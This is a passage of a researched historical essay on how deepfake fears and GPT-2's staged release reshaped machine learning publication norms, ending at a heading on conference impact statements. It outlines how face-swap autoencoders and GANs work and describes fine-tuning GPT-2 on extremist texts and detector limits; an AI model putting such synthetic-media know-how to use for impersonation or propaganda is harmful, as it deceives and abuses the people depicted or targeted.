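# How fears of deepfakes and other synthetic media changed what machine learning researchers publish and release

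## Deepfakes and the habit of open publication, 2016 to 2019

A deepfake is a synthetic video, image or audio recording in which a real person appears to do or say something they never did or said. The word comes from the username of a Reddit member who posted face-swapped pornography in late 2017. The username plays on "deep learning", the branch of machine learning used to make the videos. Deepfakes are one kind of synthetic media, a term for any video, audio, images or text that software generates or alters. The software usually relies on machine learning, which means it learns a task from examples rather than following rules a programmer wrote.

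Most of the methods behind deepfakes came from universities and company laboratories that published their work freely. As the fakes improved, some researchers began to ask whether they should keep doing so. Publication practices changed in three ways in 2019 and 2020. The San Francisco laboratory OpenAI released a text generator, GPT-2, in stages. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, required authors to write about the social effects of their work. Researchers and industry bodies also drew up guidance on what to publish. Deepfakes do not explain all of this, because people were worried about several things at once and some groups were holding code back before the term came into use.

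### What a research group can release

Researchers can release a machine learning result in several forms. A paper describes the method and reports how well it worked. Code lets other people run the method. Training data are the examples the model learned from. Weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without paying to train it again. A group can also release a finished product that needs no expertise to use. The developer loses control of an app once people download it, but with a website the weights stay on the developer's machines, and the developer can watch what users do and cut them off. People in the field now call the website arrangement structured access.

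The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, ranks these options by how much they make available. From least to most, they are an idea, a concept paper, pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-English), a detailed paper, training data, trained models, source code and a ready-made product. The fewer details researchers share, the more skill an outsider needs to reproduce the result. Smaller choices also matter, such as whether researchers include comments in the code and release the hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training.

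Whether the code or the weights matter more depends on the system. For a face-swapping program, the code matters far more, because a hobbyist can train the model at home. Training a large language model is expensive, so the weights matter more.

By the mid-2010s, machine learning researchers routinely shared much of their work. They posted papers on arXiv, a free server for preprints, and code on GitHub, a site for hosting software. This let others check results by running the code, and it earned researchers a reputation. Companies also had commercial reasons to share. Google released TensorFlow, its internal toolkit for building machine learning systems, for free in 2015. According to Nextgov's *Google Gave the World Powerful AI Tools, and the World Made Porn* (2018), big firms benefited because outsiders fixed bugs in their tools, outside projects suggested new products, and students who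 had learned on the tools became recruits who already knew them. Mazin Gilbert, a vice president at AT&T, told Nextgov that the algorithms were decades old and that the real breakthrough of the preceding years was open source.

Companies gave very little guidance with the free tools they released. The TensorFlow website had instructions for running the software but no advice on using it ethically. Harry Shum, then head of AI at Microsoft, said of guiding outside users, "I don't think we have an easy solution today." But closing the tools would also have made it harder for journalists and academics to find out what the companies were building, since they relied on open papers and code.

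### How face-swapping and image generation work

The original Reddit videos came from an autoencoder, a type of neural network. Neural networks are large stacks of simple calculations with adjustable weights. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from that list. Training adjusts the weights to make the rebuilt picture look as much like the original as possible.

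To swap faces, the programmer uses one encoder and two decoders:

1. Collect many pictures of person A and person B, usually frames from video, and crop them to the face.
2. Train the shared encoder on both sets. Decoder A learns to rebuild only A's face, and decoder B only B's.
3. Take a new frame of A, run it through the encoder, and pass the resulting numbers to decoder B.
4. Paste the output over A's face, blend the edges and colours, and repeat for every frame.

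The third step works because both people share one encoder, so its numbers come to describe what the two faces have in common, such as the direction of the gaze, the expression and the lighting. Each decoder supplies the features of one individual. Given an encoded picture of A, decoder B therefore draws B's face with A's expression. In symbols, if E is the encoder and D_A and D_B are the decoders, training pushes D_A(E(a)) towards a for each picture a of the first person, and D_B(E(b)) towards b for each picture b of the second. The fake is D_B(E(a)).

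A generative adversarial network, or GAN, works differently. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014. It consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator, D, looks at an image x and outputs the probability that it is a real photograph. Training alternates between them. The discriminator sees a mixture of real photographs and generated images, and adjusts its weights to tell them apart. The generator then adjusts its own weights so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. Formally, the discriminator tries to raise, and the generator to lower, the quantity

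average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs.

If training went perfectly, the discriminator would output one half for every image, which is no better than chance. After training, the developer discards the discriminator and keeps the generator. GANs can generate the face of a person who does not exist, and modified versions can turn one kind of picture into another.

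The first deepfake videos on Reddit were not made with GANs, though people often speak of GANs as the technology behind deepfakes in general. Two demonstrations that caused much of the early alarm used neither a GAN nor a face-swap autoencoder.

### The laboratory demonstrations

*Face2Face* (Thies, Zollhofer and colleagues, 2016) showed that a person sitting at a webcam could control the face of somebody in a YouTube clip in real time. The program fits a three-dimensional face model to both people, extracts the numbers that describe the actor's expression, and applies them to the target. Because the inside of the mouth is hard to draw convincingly, the program takes a suitable mouth from the target's own footage and warps it to fit.

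The Face2Face group published its method and demonstrated it in public, but did not release the code. Hagendorff, who records this, does not give a motive, which could have been fear of misuse, commercial plans or untidy code. Whatever the motive, researchers in synthetic media were withholding code nearly three years before OpenAI withheld any part of GPT-2. Hagendorff writes that many other research groups also withheld code. These groups did not make it a policy or invite a debate about it, and papers continued to appear. Hagendorff finds it "astounding" how unquestioningly the field published them.

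In November 2016 the software company Adobe demonstrated VoCo, a program that lets users change recorded speech by editing a transcript. An Adobe researcher took a recording of a man saying that he had kissed his dogs and his wife, typed over the words, and made him say that he had kissed "Jordan three times". According to Princeton University's *Technology edits voices like text*, to make a new word the program searches the speaker's recordings for fragments of sound that will join smoothly. It uses a robotic synthetic reading of the sentence as a guide to how the word should sound. Listeners mistook the fully automatic edits for real recordings more than 60 percent of the time.

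Adobe needed about 20 minutes of speech to do this, and it did not release the program. The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016) reported that the company described VoCo as a research project and not yet a product. A spokeswoman told the BBC that it "may or may not be released", in a story reprinted by Amwal Al Ghad, *Adobe Voco ‘Photoshop-for-voice’ arouses controversy*. Jin, Mysore and colleagues (2017) still described the system in full in *VoCo*, and their project page offers the paper, a video and experimental results.

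In July 2017, *Synthesizing Obama* (Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, 2017) described a neural network trained on many hours of Barack Obama's weekly addresses to turn the sound of his voice into mouth shapes. A second stage generated a realistic mouth for each shape and fitted it onto existing footage. The team posted the paper, the videos and a list of the YouTube clips they had trained on, and Suwajanakorn put the code for training the audio-to-mouth network on GitHub.

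In the University of Washington's *Lip-syncing Obama* (2017), Steven Seitz said that his team had "very consciously decided against" putting other people's words into someone's mouth, and that the system only turned words a person really spoke into video. This was a choice about how to use the method, which had no such limit built in. The team's project page includes a clip in which the input voice belongs to an impressionist.

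Lyrebird, a Montreal start-up, went furthest in treating publicity as the remedy. It launched in April 2017 with an invented conversation between Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton. Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice* reported that Lyrebird's software could copy a new voice from a one-minute sample. The voices still buzzed and sounded slightly robotic. On its ethics page, which The Next Web (2017) quoted, the company admitted that its technology cast doubt on recorded evidence. Its answer was to release the technology to everyone, so that people would know such copying was possible. The Face2Face researchers later expressed a similar hope about their demonstrations.

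Lyrebird's actual release was more cautious than that. A reporter tried the public beta for The Next Web's *I trained an AI to copy my voice and it scared me* (2018) and found that users had to read about 30 sentences from the screen, which stopped them from uploading a clip of somebody else. The company now spoke of introducing the technology "incrementally so that society can adapt to it". It also offered to copy any person's voice with that person's permission, though the reporter could not tell how it would check. A year before GPT-2, Lyrebird was already offering a controlled service and arguing that society needs time to adjust.

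### Reddit, FakeApp and DeepNude

None of these groups made the tool that gave deepfakes their name. In December 2017, the journalist Samantha Cole reported in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked* on a video in which the Reddit user "deepfakes" had pasted the face of the actor Gal Gadot onto a pornographic performer. Fans set up a forum for such videos, and another user released FakeApp, a program that let anyone with suitable hardware make them. The forum had about 90,000 subscribers when Reddit closed it on February 7, 2018. Other sites banned the videos too, but Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) noted that the methods and tools were still easy to find.

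Hobbyists released face-swapping code, instructions and a usable product, all built from general-purpose parts. Nextgov reported that FakeApp, according to its user guide, ran on TensorFlow, which Google had published as a general tool for machine learning. The Face2Face group withheld its code, but face-swapping spread through the hobbyists' software. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to prevent misuse by withholding the obviously dangerous projects.

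Difficulty of use was a barrier as well as secrecy. The volunteers behind *Faceswap*, a descendant of the Reddit code, write in their manifesto that the academic code was "confusing and fragmentary" and that outsiders ignored it until one individual assembled it into something that worked. This story serves their interests because it makes their hobby look like a public service. But it fits the other evidence, since misuse jumped when somebody packaged the technique, some time after researchers had published it. By that account, the top steps of Hagendorff's ranking matter far more than the lower ones, and a laboratory that publishes a paper without a usable program is withholding something that matters.

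In June 2019 an anonymous programmer was selling DeepNude, an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a realistic nude. The programmer told Vice's technology site, Motherboard, that the app used pix2pix, a GAN that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley had released as open source. The day after Motherboard's report appeared, the programmer withdrew the app, saying that "the world is not yet ready for DeepNude". Columbia Journalism Review's *After DeepNude, ideas for more conscientious coverage of synthetic media* (2019) recounts that GitHub and the chat service Discord then moved to ban copies that people had posted there. Motherboard's report had also sent so many visitors to the app's homepage that the page went down for a while. Hagendorff found that various online platforms still offered the software after its withdrawal.

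### Four different fears

A release policy that addresses one of these fears may do nothing for another, so it helps to consider the episodes separately, though commentators tended to treat them as a single threat.

Political deception got the most attention. The synthetic Obama made the danger easy to picture, as did a warning video that the news site BuzzFeed published in April 2018, in which the comedian Jordan Peele voiced a fake Obama. Resnick (2018), in *Deepfakes and Fake Media are Coming for our Memories*, points out that BuzzFeed used FakeApp, the program people were also using to make celebrity pornography. Tim Hwang, in a threat assessment for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the worry among national security officials to Russia's interference in the 2016 US election. These officials feared that machine learning would make the next such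 campaign more effective.

Fears of fraud were mostly about voices. Banks had begun to identify customers by voiceprint, and when VoCo appeared, Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at University College London, said that only testing would show whether it could fool these checks. IEEE Spectrum's *Forging Voices and Faces* also warned of blackmail and of fake videos of chief executives, which could do damage before anyone debunked them.

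People were already using deepfakes for sexual abuse. The first targets were celebrities, but by January 2019 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* was describing ordinary women whose photographs came from the web. In Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, Motherboard's reporter objected that deepfakes had become a symbol of the decay of truth, when their purpose from the start had been to use women's bodies without consent. The objection has merit, because Seitz's rule about other people's words and Lyrebird's on-screen sentences were both defences against false speech, not pornography.

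The last fear was that if anyone could fake a recording, a guilty person could dismiss a genuine one as fake. The Register raised a version of this in 2016, when Adobe proposed to mark VoCo's output with a hidden watermark, by asking whether people would then discount a genuine recording because it had none. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron gave the idea its lasting name, the "liar's dividend", in *Deep Fakes: A Looming Challenge for Privacy, Democracy, and National Security*, which they circulated in 2018 and published in the *California Law Review* in 2019. They argued that the dividend grows as the public learns about deepfakes, which is a direct problem for Lyrebird's theory that awareness is the cure.

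Chesney and Citron's article became a standard reference for the whole range of harms, from a private person's ruined reputation to a forged provocation between states. They looked for remedies mainly in law, platform policies and commercial services, and did not propose a publication policy for machine learning researchers. *What To Do About Deepfakes* explains that one of these commercial services, a tamper-proof log of a person's life, could supply a certified alibi against a fake.

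### The first proposals to publish less

Other fields had already debated whether to publish research that could be misused. In 2002 biologists published a synthesis of poliovirus, and the fear of bioterrorism that followed led a group of journal editors to declare in 2003 that they might sometimes reject a paper because its potential harm outweighed its benefit. Computer security researchers had settled on telling a software maker about a flaw first and publishing it after the maker had had time to fix it. Machine learning had no equivalent of either practice, and in 2019 Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone urged the field to borrow from both.

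Some people in the field were voicing concern by the end of 2017. That December, the NeurIPS conference hosted a workshop on machine deception, and one of its organisers, Bryce Goodman, told IEEE Spectrum that people did not always consider the long-term effects of their research or their hobbies. In *It's Time to Do Something*, first posted in March 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) complained that researchers on generative models praised the quality of their fake audio and video even though the same techniques might threaten democracy. Synthetic media was only one of their concerns, alongside lost jobs, privacy and the pay of gig workers.

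The most direct challenge to open publication came in February 2018, two weeks after Reddit's ban, when Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors from universities, civil society groups and OpenAI published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It covered attacks on computer systems, physical attacks with drones and other machines, and political uses such as surveillance and fake video. They asked researchers to take possible misuse of their work seriously when choosing what to study and share. They argued that openness was not a "binary variable", a phrase that Hagendorff quotes. They wanted the field to explore options including a risk assessment before publication and "central access" licensing, under which customers use a capability through a service without receiving the system itself.

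The project grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, ten months before the first report on the Reddit videos, so it did not begin as a response to deepfakes, despite its timing. The researchers involved were already worried about misuse of AI in general, and fake video gave them a vivid example. The scandal surely helped the project find readers.

OpenAI began in 2015 with a promise to encourage its researchers to publish and to share their code. In April 2018 it wrote in its Charter, a statement of principles, that it still published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The Charter does not mention deepfakes or synthetic media. Its subject is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous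 systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so the reason it gave for publishing less was much broader than fake video. OpenAI first acted on that expectation ten months later, with a model that wrote text.

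## How OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 and said it would not release the full model's weights, the training code or the training data. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. Over the next nine months it released three larger versions, ending with the full model.

### What GPT-2 could do

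GPT-2 works by predicting words. Given the start of a text, it outputs a probability for every word that might come next. To write, the program picks a word using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole passage of n words is therefore a product:

P(w1) × P(w2 | w1) × ... × P(wn | w1, ..., wn−1)

Here P(w2 | w1) means the probability of the second word given the first. Training adjusts the weights to make the probability of real text as high as possible.

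The real text came from 8 million web pages. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it used pages Reddit users had linked to and other users had given at least three points, which it treated as a rough sign of quality. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (weights), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict words, but the model could also summarise articles, answer simple questions and translate a little. It scored 70.7 percent on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7 percent, and people score above 92 percent. GPT-2's writing attracted more notice than its test scores. It produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects that were common in its training data, such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical subjects.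 It also sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI disclosed that it had picked the published samples by hand.

### Why OpenAI held the model back

OpenAI said people might misuse such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or fake posts on social media, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It also said that further training on Amazon reviews would let the model write reviews with a chosen star rating.

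OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, told a US House committee in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019) that staff grew more worried about GPT-2 as they saw the range of text it could produce. Before the release, they tried prompts in different styles. A prompt that sounded like news made a news article more likely, and a prompt from fiction could lead to something like a children's story. Clark admitted that OpenAI had not known how to gather systematic evidence about the threat, or how to weigh that threat against the model's usefulness to scientists. It chose caution partly to get researchers to discuss publication norms, the shared expectations about what to disclose, when and to whom.

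In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that the public would need to become more sceptical of text online, just as deepfakes called for more scepticism about images. It also argued that GPT-2, "combined with earlier results on synthetic imagery, audio, and video", implied that fake content and disinformation campaigns were getting cheaper. In a footnote, it suggested that politicians might consider penalties for misusing text generators, as some had proposed for deepfakes.

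Most of OpenAI's reasons for the staged release did not depend on deepfakes. All four misuses it listed involve text. In the announcement, OpenAI also quoted its Charter's prediction that it would publish less. Miles Brundage, who had led the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, co-wrote the announcement with six others. Looking back at 2019, the Georgetown research centre CSET described deepfake videos as part of the backdrop, along with authoritarian uses of machine learning.

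Fear of deepfakes contributed to the decision but probably was not the main cause. Deepfakes gave OpenAI a comparison that readers already understood, and the House hearing on deepfakes gave Clark an audience. In explaining its decision, OpenAI cited the fears of political deception and fraud that deepfakes had raised, but not sexual abuse, which was the main actual use of deepfakes.

OpenAI wrote that some researchers could already reproduce its results and publish them. It hoped only to limit how many organisations could do so at first, and to give the field more time for discussion. It called the decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

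OpenAI gave another explanation in 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It said it had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had done with GPT-2. Brundage, who had left the company by then, objected publicly. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that "none of it" was motivated by the idea of a sudden jump.

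The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage. People could have attempted each of the listed misuses with GPT-2 itself, and OpenAI's argument did not depend on how general intelligence would arrive. But the later account is partly right that OpenAI was practising for something bigger. OpenAI said in February 2019 that it expected such concerns to grow, and Clark told the committee that learning to respond to fake media would better prepare OpenAI for other AI capabilities in the future.

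### From one refusal to four stages

In February OpenAI published no schedule for releasing the larger models and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the plan for stages in May, in an update to the announcement that defined staged release as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The pauses would let people study each model, discuss what it meant for society and look at its effects before the next one came out. Later descriptions, including OpenAI's own, present February as the first stage, which makes the plan look more settled than it was.

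The model sizes in early articles differ from those in later ones because OpenAI had miscounted. OpenAI acknowledged the error in the notes that accompany its code.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | First reported as | What OpenAI released with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | Technical paper; code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Sample outputs from all four models; part of the training text; a simple detector |
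| August | 774 million | 762 million | A template agreement for sharing models; a report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector; an updated report |

In May, OpenAI published about 250,000 sample outputs for each model and setting, including the two models it was still withholding. Researchers could use these to train detectors or look for bias before anyone outside OpenAI had the larger models. The samples were much less useful to spammers, who would want to generate new text on a chosen subject.

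OpenAI also explained what it had considered before the May release. It looked at how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model, how much human work this took, and how soon other groups would build and publish something similar. It considered any misuse it could observe, what experts suspected about misuse it could not observe, and demonstrations such as the review generator. It weighed the potential for misuse against the demand for beneficial uses, and asked outsiders for advice. It concluded that the 355-million-parameter model was riskier than the small one but much less risky than the full one, and that many groups could already train something like it.

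By August the evidence was mixed. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet published a full-size model. OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model, but wrote in the same post that research on how readers judged synthetic text had made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models. It planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the new model changed its mind, but it did not say how bad the findings would have to be.

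In May OpenAI had promised to share its "heuristics for release decisions". Its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), describes many considerations but no rule for combining them. They write that it was difficult to weigh harms and benefits before publication, and they recommend that the field develop frameworks for doing so. Outsiders could follow OpenAI's reasoning after each decision but could not have predicted the next decision from it.

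### The partners and their agreement

OpenAI gave four research organisations early access to its larger models:

- Cornell University studied how easily people believe disinformation that a language model has written.
- The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied how extremists might use GPT-2.
- The University of Oregon worked on prompts that reveal a model's biases.
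- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software can still detect GPT-2's text after someone has fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further on a narrower set of texts.

Some partners signed a legal agreement and received the model. OpenAI could also offer a secure interface that let a partner generate text without having the weights, which was an early, small form of structured access.

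Solaiman and colleagues published a summary of the agreement for others to adapt. The partner could use the model only for research that OpenAI had approved, and could not sell anything based on it or pass it to anyone else. The partner had to report on its progress every four weeks, write up its findings at the end, and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds. The agreement strictly limited OpenAI's liability and left the partner's unlimited.

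The safety veto was narrower than a general right to block papers, but it gave OpenAI some control over what its partners could publish. OpenAI was also relying on those partners for evidence about its own release decision, and the Cornell and Middlebury researchers became co-authors of its report. These ties don't make the partners' findings wrong, but the partners should not count as outside auditors.

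Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that every agreement took a long time to negotiate and that each new partner increased the chance of a leak or a hack. They suggested that a future system could vet researchers once and then give them access to several models on the same terms.

### Would readers believe it?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, and Miles McCain, of the group Politiwatch, ran the studies that had the most obvious influence on the release. They described the first in an article for *Foreign Affairs*, which Majalla reprinted as *Not Your Father's Bots*. They took a *New York Times* article on a seized North Korean ship, gave GPT-2 its two opening paragraphs, had it write 20 continuations, and chose the three most convincing. In an online survey, 500 people read the two real paragraphs, followed by either one of those three continuations or the rest of the real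 article.

Among readers of the real article, 83 percent found it credible, compared with 72 percent for the most successful synthetic version and 58 percent for the least successful. About a quarter of the real article's readers said they would share it on social media, and readers of the synthetic versions were about as willing.

The 72 percent figure was the best result from three texts that Kreps and McCain had picked out of 20, and each text began with two paragraphs of genuine *Times* reporting. They chose this design to imitate a campaign in which a person writes the opening lie, GPT-2 writes the rest, and the person throws away the failures. Their result is good evidence about that kind of campaign, but much weaker evidence about a machine that writes and posts articles with nobody checking them. The texts came from the 355-million-parameter model, which the public already had.

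The second study, which Solaiman and colleagues include in their report, tested stories generated without human supervision. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of its three larger models, all from the first sentence of the same *Times* article. A program removed advertisements and other stray text, and nobody selected the best stories. Kreps and McCain recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read one story and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total from 1 to 10.

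The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. Model size roughly doubled at each step. The first doubling added 0.65 points, a statistically significant increase, while the second added 0.19 points, which was not statistically significant.

One of OpenAI's arguments for releasing the full model was that its text seemed only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter model's. In November, OpenAI wrote that the credibility scores "make us more inclined to release the 1.5B model". Anyone who wanted to deceive readers could already download the 774-million-parameter model, so the risk of releasing the full one was only the extra harm it made possible.

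That reasoning is sensible, but relying on it has a few problems. One is that the size of the gain depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. The gain over the 355-million-parameter model was 0.84 points, but OpenAI had made the 774-million-parameter model the relevant comparison by releasing it three months earlier. If a developer compares each model only with the last one it released, it can make many small increases without ever having to justify the total increase.

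Average ratings may also understate how useful the full model would be to a propagandist who picks out the best outputs, as Kreps and McCain did in their first study. They found that the full model's advantage was mostly in its best stories. Nineteen of its 200 readers gave perfect ratings, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model.

The survey was small, and the researchers expected that with more respondents the difference between the two largest models would become statistically significant. They also ran the surveys one model at a time, so differences between the groups of respondents could have affected the scores. All the stories were generated from the same sentence about a ship. The evidence supports the claim that the largest model's stories were not much more credible on average, but not the stronger claim that the model was no more dangerous.

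The written comments suggest why the scores differed so little. Many respondents noticed mistakes and explained them away. But one reader of a story from the 355-million-parameter model objected that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some respondents suspected "fake news", but none said they thought a machine had written what they read. In *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* for Brookings, Kreps and McCain argued that text generators could be a greater problem than deepfake videos because people share so much text online.

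The journal version of *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) appeared a year after the full release of GPT-2. It reports that people were largely unable to tell GPT-2's articles from human ones, but that reading them did little to change anyone's views on policy. The scores that OpenAI used in 2019 measured only whether readers found the text credible, not whether it persuaded them.

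### Could extremists use it?

The Middlebury researchers tested whether someone could adapt GPT-2 to generate propaganda. They collected white supremacist, jihadist Islamist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist texts. The white supremacist texts were manifestos by people who had carried out or attempted mass shootings, and the jihadist texts were translated speeches by the leader of the Islamic State. For the other two ideologies, they used magazines, books and political philosophy because recent material was harder to find.

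They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each set. They gave every copy the same opening phrase, about the greatest danger facing the world, and lengthened the text by feeding the last sentence of each output back in as the next prompt. They produced about 50 outputs from each copy this way.

There is no accepted way to score ideology, so the researchers measured vocabulary. They listed the most distinctive words in each copy's output and used software to sort the outputs by topic. The outputs fell into clear groups that matched their source texts. Sometimes a copy's output contradicted the ideology of its source texts. One output from the white supremacist copy attacked Christianity for several lines, apparently because one of the manifestos set out its opponents' arguments in order to answer them.

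OpenAI summarised the study as finding that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 for misuse. The study showed that such misuse was feasible for trained researchers using texts they had gathered themselves. They had not yet tested whether anyone found the output convincing, although they planned to survey experts and ordinary readers. Their report was dated October 2019, and OpenAI released the full model early the next month.

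### Why a 95 percent detector is not enough

OpenAI built several detectors to test how well software could spot GPT-2's text, since reliable detection would make releasing the model much less risky.

Detection accuracy depended heavily on how GPT-2 chose its words. The program can pick from all possible next words according to their probabilities, or from only the 40 most likely. The second method, called top-k sampling (here k is 40), leaves a statistical trace because rare words disappear. Solaiman and colleagues first tried a simple detector based on how often words and pairs of words occurred. It was right 93 percent of the time on top-k text from the full model, but only 74 percent of the time on text generated without the restriction. For the smallest model the figures were 97 and 88 percent, so text from larger models was harder to detect.

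OpenAI's best detector used RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. OpenAI trained it to distinguish real web pages from GPT-2 outputs, and it reached about 95 percent accuracy on the full model's text. It did best when trained on text from nucleus sampling, a method that considers only the most likely words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Detectors trained only on top-k text did no better than chance on text sampled without restrictions. Short passages were also hard to classify. Accuracy passed 90 percent only at around 70 English words, which is longer than many social media posts.

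OpenAI measured the 95 percent on a test set of 5,000 human texts and 5,000 synthetic ones. On a real website, people would presumably have written most of the texts, so a larger share of those the detector flagged as synthetic would be human-written than in the test.

Suppose that 1 text in 100 is synthetic. Suppose also that the detector catches 95 percent of synthetic texts and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones. The second figure is an assumption, since a 95 percent accuracy does not by itself fix the rate of false alarms. Now give the detector 10,000 texts:

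- 100 are synthetic, and it flags 95 of them.
- 9,900 are human, and it flags 5 percent of them, which is 495.
- It flags 590 texts in total, of which 95 are synthetic.

Only about 16 percent of the flagged texts are synthetic, so a website that deleted everything the detector flagged would delete about five human texts for each synthetic one. In general, if p is the share of synthetic texts, t the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged text is synthetic is

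pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

In the balanced test set p was one half, which under the same assumptions makes this chance 95 percent.

OpenAI had anticipated the problem in August, when it estimated that a detector would need to be between 99.9 and 99.99 percent accurate in practice. If the detector is 99.9 percent accurate on both kinds of text, about 91 percent of the texts it flags in the example are synthetic. At 99.99 percent accuracy, about 99 percent are synthetic.

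A detector that misses most synthetic text can still be useful if it almost never flags human text. The Middlebury researchers tested Grover, a detector from another laboratory, on human text and on text from their fine-tuned copies of GPT-2. It missed most of the synthetic text but labelled nearly all the human text correctly. They argued that if such a detector flags even one or two percent of the posts from a network of accounts, an investigator has good reason to examine the whole network. Their sample was small, so this is more a promising idea than a result. It also requires someone to have already grouped the accounts.

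OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own detector. Solaiman and colleagues recommended combining it with human judgement and metadata, such as how quickly somebody types or how many accounts share an IP address. OpenAI also released the detector's code, though it acknowledged that people could use it to practise avoiding detection.

### Looking for people who might misuse it

OpenAI also tried to find out whether anyone was misusing the models it had already released. Its staff watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns, and talked to security experts and officials in defence and intelligence. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential misusers into three tiers by skill and resources.

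The lowest tier consisted of people with few skills, who might have strong political beliefs or just be curious. People in the middle tier could program well enough to build a product such as a spam tool. The top tier consisted of what security specialists call advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded groups, often working for a government, that pursue an aim over a long time.

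OpenAI found people in the lower two tiers discussing misuse of GPT-2 in public forums, and a small number announced plans. They showed little understanding of machine learning, and OpenAI found no clear cases of them sharing malicious code. The discussion had declined by the middle of May. OpenAI thought that media attention after its announcement had caused much of it, so the warning seems to have interested some of the people OpenAI was worried about. By November some were discussing how GPT-2 could help with spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw nobody writing the code to do it. It concluded that the threat from these groups was less immediate than it had thought.

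Solaiman and colleagues considered groups in the top tier the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and the hardest to observe. OpenAI could not put significant resources into tracking them and left this to governments and specialised companies. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but it did not know what most groups in the top tier were doing.

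The monitoring had other gaps. OpenAI relied on what people said in public, so it would have missed anyone who used GPT-2 quietly. It could not search the web for synthetic text instead, because its detectors were not accurate enough. It also could not learn the status of most efforts to replicate GPT-2, since laboratories usually keep unfinished work private. Until November the public had only the smaller models, so a lack of misuse was weak evidence about what people would do with the full one. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and said that it could not be aware of all threats.

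Solaiman and colleagues worried that someone would build an easy public tool for producing synthetic text in bulk, and they compared this to the app that had spread deepfakes. The comparison is good, because by 2019 anyone could already try GPT-2 on websites without programming. Withholding the largest model did little to prevent this, because someone could build such a tool around one of the smaller models.

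### Releasing the full model

OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter model on Tuesday, November 5, 2019, the same day ADTmag published *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). Besides the small gain in credibility and the lack of visible misuse, OpenAI pointed to what people had done with the smaller models. Programmers had used GPT-2 to complete code, Grammarly had studied it for correcting grammar, and others had made poems and games with it.

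Bias had been among the worries in February, and OpenAI also checked whether the largest model was more biased than the next largest. Its staff read at least 100 outputs for each test prompt. GPT-2 tended to describe criminals as men, for example, and to connect the word "God" with Christianity. The staff found no statistically significant difference between the two models in gender, racial or religious bias. OpenAI published the results with the model and warned that the tests were not comprehensive.

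Replication had also weakened the case for waiting. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy was no longer workable, since OpenAI had described the model and released smaller versions, and motivated people could rebuild the rest. By November other groups had released language models larger than GPT-2, so withholding it can have protected people very little. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, and its main remaining reason was the one it stated, to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

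## How conferences came to ask for impact statements, and what the statements did

Conferences could influence far more people than OpenAI's decision about releasing GPT-2, because machine learning researchers build their careers on publishing at a few of them. In 2020 NeurIPS, which received more than 9,000 papers that year, began requiring authors to write about the good and bad effects their work might have on society. A year later it replaced the requirement with a checklist, which it still uses.

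### A proposal to change peer review

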